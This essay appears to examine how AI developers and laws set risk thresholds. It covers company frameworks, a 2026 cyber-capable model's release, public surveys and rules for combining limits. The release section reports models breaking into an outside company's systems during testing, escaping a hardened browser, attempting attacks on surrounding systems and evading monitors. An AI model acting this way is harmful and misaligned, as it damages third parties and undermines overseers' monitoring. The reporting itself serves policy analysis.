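| Trigger | One of four capability thresholds, covering known weapons, novel weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability, for example in biology or cybersecurity | A "critical capability level", with an alert threshold below it |
| Response | Maintain stated protections and publish an assessment of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Security measures, and a written safety case before release |
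| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who may change the document | The board, on a proposal from the same two officers | For the Governance Framework, company staff, with a board committee overseeing material changes | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes |

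A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The company then keeps its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in place. These include defences against theft of the model and programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

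Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to catch a model that could reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If a model trips the alert but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold.

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold margin for further scaling. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that, in the first year, one round of tests finished three days late and tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, because rushing made the tests worse, and dropped the sixfold figure, because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. Both reasons are sensible, but a longer interval between tests calls for a larger margin, and the company replaced the figure with informal estimates.

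None of the three companies publishes a limit on the probability of harm that may remain after safeguards. Instead, Anthropic asks whether attackers become "significantly" more likely to succeed, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind asks whether the risk is "acceptable". The inventors of LAC worried that two rangers could interpret a standard written in words differently, and Google DeepMind concedes that its own assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

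The companies also disagree about which harms need a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy does not, although earlier versions listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment. A hacking ability that triggers OpenAI's strictest requirements would therefore not, by itself, cross any threshold in Anthropic's main policy. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores hacking, because it deals with some other risks in its usage policy and in separate documents for regulators.

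### One threshold, from test to release

In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

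OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August, the company concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The Park Service's warning light in Yosemite did not commit anyone to act, but OpenAI acted on its warning before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

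OpenAI's best-known pause had a different cause. Earlier that summer, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. The two-week pause came after an outsider had already been harmed, which is the kind of delay the court objected to in the Yosemite case.

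Meanwhile, OpenAI continued testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

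The remaining question was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra improved on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two main ways. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation designed to check whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

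OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, but did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards could block the answer or lead the company to restrict the attacker's account. Whether a 91.5% refusal rate is sufficient also depends on how many attackers try, what they could do with one answer and how much damage is tolerable. Evidence can help answer the first two questions, but the third is a value judgment, which the company made on behalf of everyone whose computers Astra might help to attack.

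OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI called for further work on this weakness but did not treat it as a reason to delay the release.

The decision also hindered defenders. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted this would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. A hospital's security team could therefore lose a useful tool because of a restriction meant partly to protect hospitals. Outside experts helped test the model, but the framework gave neither hospitals nor their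 patients a say in the decision.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training more fully and to reflect what future models can do. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but it will come just as models are reaching the highest level in the old version. The inventors of LAC worried that managers would weaken standards at such moments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

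### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this language.

The promise had always included an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding.

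One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

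The company also said that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, but judged it "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

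These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models and influence policy. A pause meant to reduce risk could therefore increase it. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

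The argument depends on comparing what would happen if Anthropic stopped with what would happen if it continued. Stopping would be worse only if rivals soon took its place and Anthropic's presence at the frontier made the others safer. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing both. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If they all accept it, none will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did.

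The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, extend them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry do much more, including making a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security against theft by the most capable attackers outside any safety agreement. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

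Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic may still pause in that case, as version 3.1 of the policy made explicit, but it is not required to.

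In LAC's terms, the old policy made safety the ultimately constraining goal, apart from the footnote. Development could continue only while the company had adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, a company in a close race can compromise safety instead of limiting development, but only down to the protections it promises to keep whatever others do. Unlike the inventors of LAC, Anthropic debated which goal should prevail, and it published its reasons.

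In place of the promise, the company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the total risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

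### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, although the views are their own. They disliked the new version at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep promises it will not follow. They are also less worried than others about the loss of the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

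They also value Anthropic's Risk Reports, especially because these cover models the company uses only internally. They point out that Anthropic has not weakened any existing protection. The company has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable.

However, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then defends the release will not have the same effect. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and may now weaken their promises without adding any reports. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could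 have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety.

Their most persistent objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. In April, Anthropic revised its policy to allow more outside oversight, letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July it weakened internal oversight by dropping its promise to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must now see the complete reports, and the others receive versions with minimal omissions.

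I would put more weight on a case that their assessment mentions only briefly.

 

Until February, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic was still examining the danger, as it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage, but it removed the threshold just as a model approached it, before the threshold had limited anything.

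### Measuring a model against its rivals

All three companies' rules now let them consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also allows marginal risk arguments, but if these arguments play a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

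The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a hospital's network, withholding an equally capable one protects few patients and deprives other users of its benefits.

Limiting the risk each new model may add can still let total risk grow as releases accumulate. Suppose a company may release a model if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. If five companies each release two models a year, all ten releases can pass, even though together they may raise that chance by a full percentage point. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ziosi and colleagues warned that total risk can grow in this way without anyone detecting it. Surveys of park visitors can drift similarly, as people come to accept the crowding they are used to.

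A fixed baseline prevents the drift. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but when Google DeepMind then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may compare the model with its present rivals. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be judged acceptable because rival models crossed it earlier.

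Anthropic's reports are a partial remedy, because the company has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Readers could then see the total rising, though nobody would have to stop it. An agreement between developers could do more. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI has proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be.

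### What the law requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is the most detailed legal instrument. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and to include one tier that their model has not yet reached. They must leave a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code does not specify where to set the tiers.

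OpenAI's Governance Framework shows how a company can fill in this outline. It sets three tiers for each of three risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. The top cyber tier repeats the threshold that Astra met. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and sets no tiers. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

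The European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December, the Commission could penalise a developer for failing to manage serious risks, but it had no official figure for how much risk is too much.

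California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, explain their thresholds and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Both laws make it easier to hold a company to what it has published, but neither specifies what its threshold should be.

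The laws do define how bad a harm has to be before it counts, and here their figures differ from the companies' own.

| Document | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
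| OpenAI's Governance Framework | More than 50 killed in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No general figure; for novel weapons, consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | No figure |

An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but not severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may use different definitions, and keeps one for regulators and the other for its own approach. The two rows that look alike also differ slightly. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would count under SB 53, but OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths.

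All these figures describe severity, but a risk threshold also requires a likelihood, and none of the documents in the table gives one. Two companies could agree that 50 deaths is a catastrophe and both comply with California's law, even if one accepted a probability of it a thousand times higher than the other did.

### How outsiders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published scores for the 12 companies' frameworks. They based 65 criteria on risk management in other dangerous industries, and examined how each company identified, analysed, reduced and governed its risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

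Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. The researchers found that companies generally did not state a numerical risk tolerance or specify a capability at which they would pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than how they behaved, and the criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, but neither has added a numerical limit on risk, and Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause.

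The people exposed to the risks have little say in setting the thresholds. Anthropic consults its trustees when it changes its policy, and seeks comments on its Risk Reports from staff and usually from trusted outside experts. OpenAI's Governance Framework allows the company to ask experts and "other stakeholders" to help assess risks and safeguards, but does not require it to ask anyone how much risk they would accept. Neither company's document gives a hospital patient or a small business owner an opportunity like the one citizens had in the Bob Marshall Wilderness, where someone who disliked every proposed limit on damaged trees could suggest another and see the group adopt it. Researchers have proposed ways to involve the public.

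## Which AI harms do groups judge differently?

Opinion polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but most polls don't ask why. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys and found that more people viewed AI negatively than positively in every one. Wording affected the size of the gap, partly because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In a Pew Research Center survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.

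Whoever sets a threshold needs to know what people are concerned about, which Pew's question on whether they are more concerned or excited about AI does not measure. Someone who expects an AI-assisted epidemic would give the same answer, "more concerned than excited," as someone who objects to losing a job so that an employer can save money.

Groups also answer general questions about AI differently. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). But respondents may call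 a risk "serious" because they think it is likely or because they think it is grave, and they may call an impact "negative" because they think it is unfair. Neither survey can therefore separate disagreements about likelihood from disagreements about which harms count or who should bear them.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2024 answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

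| Share of people who | Public | Experts | What a gap could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% | Likelihood |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | Likelihood |
| Are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% | Any of the three kinds |
| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% | Any of the three kinds |
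| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | Little gap |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | No gap |
| Expect AI to benefit them more than harm them | 24% | 76% | Likelihood or exposure |

The answers about the number of jobs are forecasts, so employment figures will eventually show who was right. Experts were not always more optimistic than the public, and were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

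Concern about job losses depends on what losses people expect and how much they think those losses matter. If only people who expected fewer jobs were highly concerned, and experts who expected this were as likely to be highly concerned as others who did, about 34% of experts would have been highly concerned, but only 25% were. Experts may therefore also think job losses matter less, or they may expect smaller losses, but the survey can't show which.

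Groups that agree about harms may still want different limits because they disagree about benefits, and people who expect no benefit have little reason to accept even a small risk. In O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), 4,260 AI researchers answered some of the questions used in earlier surveys of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as ways that AI could harm people. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

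This comparison is approximate. Only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey. Those who did worked in 92 countries, although those in the UK gave much the same answers as the rest. They responded in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and their views may have changed since.

### The chance of a catastrophe

Disagreement about likelihood is greatest for the worst outcomes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Better information might narrow the gap, although people who are already worried may also be more likely to study the subject.

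In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but some gave much higher figures, which raised the average to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard University, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median answer of about 50%. These people had chosen to attend and the wording differed slightly, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how far the public and researchers disagree, though it does show how unrepresentative the audience at a public meeting on AI risk might be.

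People who think a catastrophe is likely don't always make it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group.

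Voters who seem unconcerned about extinction may believe that politicians can't prevent it, or they may have given the pollster a careless answer. Researchers' answers also need careful interpretation. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry most about criminals, so the answers show what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is.

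### How much risk people would accept

A survey of 933 Australians came closer to measuring risk tolerance. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Because the question gave everyone the same probability and benefits, people who answered differently probably disagreed about values, unless they doubted the figures or imagined different catastrophes.

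A 1% limit would be close to the middle of opinion in this survey, much like the point where a norm curve crosses zero. But it would expose half of the respondents to a risk they had rejected. Planners could send anglers and walkers to separate valleys, but a global catastrophe would affect everyone.

Eighty percent of the Australians surveyed would also support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. But choosing a delay in a survey doesn't require giving anything up. A patient who hopes that AI will help find a treatment within the decade might answer differently from a healthy person. Similarly, hikers might accept more crowded trails if they knew how many people a stricter limit would exclude.

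The survey also found that 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. This finding is harder to turn into a limit because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If people had a billion conversations with AI systems every day, and each carried a 1 in 30 million risk of death, about 12,000 people would die each year, 80 times as many as in aviation. Someone therefore has to choose between a limit per use and a limit per year before the public's answer can be used to make a decision.

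Surveys of risk tolerance and forecasts of risk have to define the harm in the same way before anyone can tell whether the risk exceeds the limit. Half of the Australians rejected a 1% risk, and Noetel cites expert forecasters' estimates of 2% to 12% by 2100. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no additional precautions. But their definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in damage and the collapse of privacy, as well as a million deaths. A person who rejects a 1% chance of mass death might accept a 1% chance of losing $100 billion.

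### Who expects to bear the harm

Few surveys ask about exposure directly, but McClain and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed were three times as likely as the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. An expert who considers the risks worth taking may therefore be counting on benefits that many other people don't expect to receive. Personal exposure doesn't explain all of the public's concern, though. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans expected AI to harm society on balance, but only 31% expected it to harm them.

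Women are more doubtful about AI than men. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 22% of men and 12% of women among the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was wider among experts (63% of men and 36% of women). Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain female experts' doubts. It may not explain much of the gap among the public either. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, although men use them more often.

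Women may expect AI to serve them less well. Among the experts, 75% thought that AI's designers did at least a fairly good job of considering men's views, but only 44% thought so about women's views. Female researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey were more likely than male researchers to stress that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. These answers suggest a disagreement about exposure to harm, but a survey question about AI's overall effect can't confirm it. McClain and colleagues also had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately.

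### Judging the same images

Researchers can show everyone the same AI output so that people's disagreements about harm don't come from different forecasts. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, many of them violent, sexual or prejudiced. They used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

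The table shows the probability that a rater from one group would score an image higher than a rater from another. A probability of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters above White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are all statistically significant but small, and the difference between generations is negligible. A rater's gender or ethnicity would hardly help you predict their score. Individuals disagreed much more than groups did, with an overall agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Everyday disagreement is probably lower, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided an earlier set of trained raters.

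Some smaller groups had more distinct views. Black raters from Generation Z, for example, agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. A company that averaged all the scores, or compared only men with women, would miss this difference.

Groups' ratings differed less when raters considered harm to others. People may recognise that an image would hurt someone else even if it doesn't bother them. This could help different groups agree on a limit, but the finding concerns offensive pictures and may not apply to lost jobs or epidemics.

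*SimBench* (2025) describes a dataset in which 173 raters from the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected both demographic and psychological information about its raters, which may explain more of the variation between individuals than demographic information alone.

National polls are a poor substitute for such comparisons. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of 3,543 Australians said that AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years. That figure is close to the 27% of American voters who thought extinction likely, but this doesn't show that the countries agree, because a person can believe that a risk exists without considering it likely.

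### Which harms belong in a framework

A threshold can address only those of these disagreements that concern the harms it covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of its main framework. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work, but persuasion no longer has a capability threshold that could hold back a release.

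OpenAI wanted to concentrate on risks it has to prepare for in advance, so it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition makes sense because nobody can recall a pathogen after an attack, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. If people misuse a model for propaganda, a developer may be able to detect it and change the rules. A short list also keeps staff from spreading their attention too thinly.

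A condition that favours sudden harms can lead a company to overlook gradual ones. Public trust, for example, could erode without any single change large enough to prompt action. The "net new" condition also excludes old harms that AI makes more common. A person whom a biased system turns down for a job is still harmed, even though employers discriminated before AI existed. The developer may consider that harm remediable because it can correct the model, while the applicant, who has lost the job, may not.

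*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for intolerable risk in eight areas. Three of them (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy) resemble the subjects of companies' frameworks. The others are persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds because these risks affect everyone.

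This list is closer to the public's stated concerns, but it makes thresholds harder to design. If every model shows some bias, a limit on discrimination could be strict enough to block every release or too loose to block any.

Rights pose a deeper problem for risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who sees significant conceptual and practical difficulties in translating harms such as discrimination into the terms of risk management. Suppose a regulator allowed a hiring system to discriminate unlawfully against 1 applicant in 1,000. The system might discriminate far less than human recruiters do, but that applicant could object that a regulator may not ration rights. A limit could still be useful as a trigger for an investigation, provided nobody treats the cases below it as permitted.

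Public concern isn't enough to decide which list of harms is better. If companies included only the harms that people worry about most, they might neglect biological weapons, which could kill millions even if few people think about them. But including only the harms that specialists can measure and consider catastrophic leaves out much of what the public objects to. Of the three harms that researchers and the British public chose most often, only cybercrime closely matches a category that OpenAI tracks.

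### What specialists disagree about

Specialists also disagree about what thresholds should do. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 of the 379 experts invited took part, rating their agreement with a set of 98 statements. Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by the computation used in training, and almost as much on whether capability thresholds should determine when developers pause.

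Participants from private companies differed from the rest on several points.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |

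People in companies may trust the tests more because they know them better, or because they would bear the cost of stricter oversight. Only about 22% of participants worked in the private sector, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. The confidence interval for the gap on notifying a public body runs from 0.31 to 1.35 points.

Most of these disputes are about method and don't clearly fit any of the three kinds of disagreement. The survey covered how thresholds should work, but not how much risk they should allow.

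### Where groups agree

Groups agree most about a few familiar harms and the need for outside control. Experts and the public are about equally concerned about false information and bias, and 57% of experts and 55% of the public want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Groups also agree on some forecasts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050.

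Negotiators can start from these shared judgments. If they already agree that cybercrime belongs on the list of harms, they can spend their time deciding how to measure it and how much is too much. But people who agree that a harm belongs on the list may still disagree about where to set the limit, and two people who are "highly concerned" about bias may want very different rules.

Specialists largely agree about who should set the thresholds. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, they firmly rejected leaving the decision to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They supported advice from academic and research institutions (1.43) more strongly than advice from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66), and some worried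 that people without technical knowledge would have little to contribute. That concern is reasonable when a panel estimates how likely a cyberattack is, but much weaker when it decides how much a patient's privacy matters or who should bear the losses, because technical training doesn't qualify anyone to answer those questions for other people.

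## How can one limit be set when groups still disagree?

After meetings and surveys, groups may still want different limits on a harm for which only one limit can be set. Whoever sets it then needs a rule for turning the groups' preferred limits into one, and the choice of rule can matter as much as those preferences.

Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to decide claims for a disability benefit, and the system wrongly refuses some people who qualify. Staff can catch these errors by rechecking refusals, but the more they recheck, the longer everyone waits. Knowing this, five groups each name their preferred limit on the error rate. Claimants choose 0.1%, family carers 0.5%, the staff who handle appeals 1%, a taxpayers' association 2%, and the system's developer 10%.

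### Combining five numbers

The agency could adopt the 0.1% limit chosen by claimants, the strictest group. No group would then face more errors than its own limit allows. But claimants would decide for everyone, and consulting more groups could never loosen the limit.

The mean is 2.72%, which is looser than four of the five groups want. It also rewards exaggeration. The developer wants 10%, and could bring the mean to exactly that by claiming to want 46.4%. A claim of 50% would raise it to 10.72%. Claimants have little room to exaggerate in the other direction because an error rate can't fall below zero, and claiming 0% would lower the mean by only 0.02 percentage points.

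The median, the middle number when the agency lists all five in order, is 1%. It stays at 1% whether the developer says 10% or 50%. A 1% limit would also win a vote against any other limit, since three of the five groups prefer it to anything looser and three prefer it to anything stricter.

The agency could also weight each group's limit by the group's exposure to harm. Suppose claimants bear 40% of the harm from errors, carers 30%, appeals staff 20%, taxpayers 10% and the developer none. The weighted mean is then 0.59%, and the developer gains nothing by exaggerating its limit, so it would exaggerate its exposure instead. If it persuaded the agency that damage to its reputation deserved a tenth of the total weight, the weighted mean would rise to 1.53%.

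| Rule | Limit | Limit if the developer claims 50% | People wrongly refused per 100,000 who qualify (honest answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest group | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Mean weighted by exposure | 0.59% | 0.59% | 590 |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Mean | 2.72% | 10.72% | 2,720 |

### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

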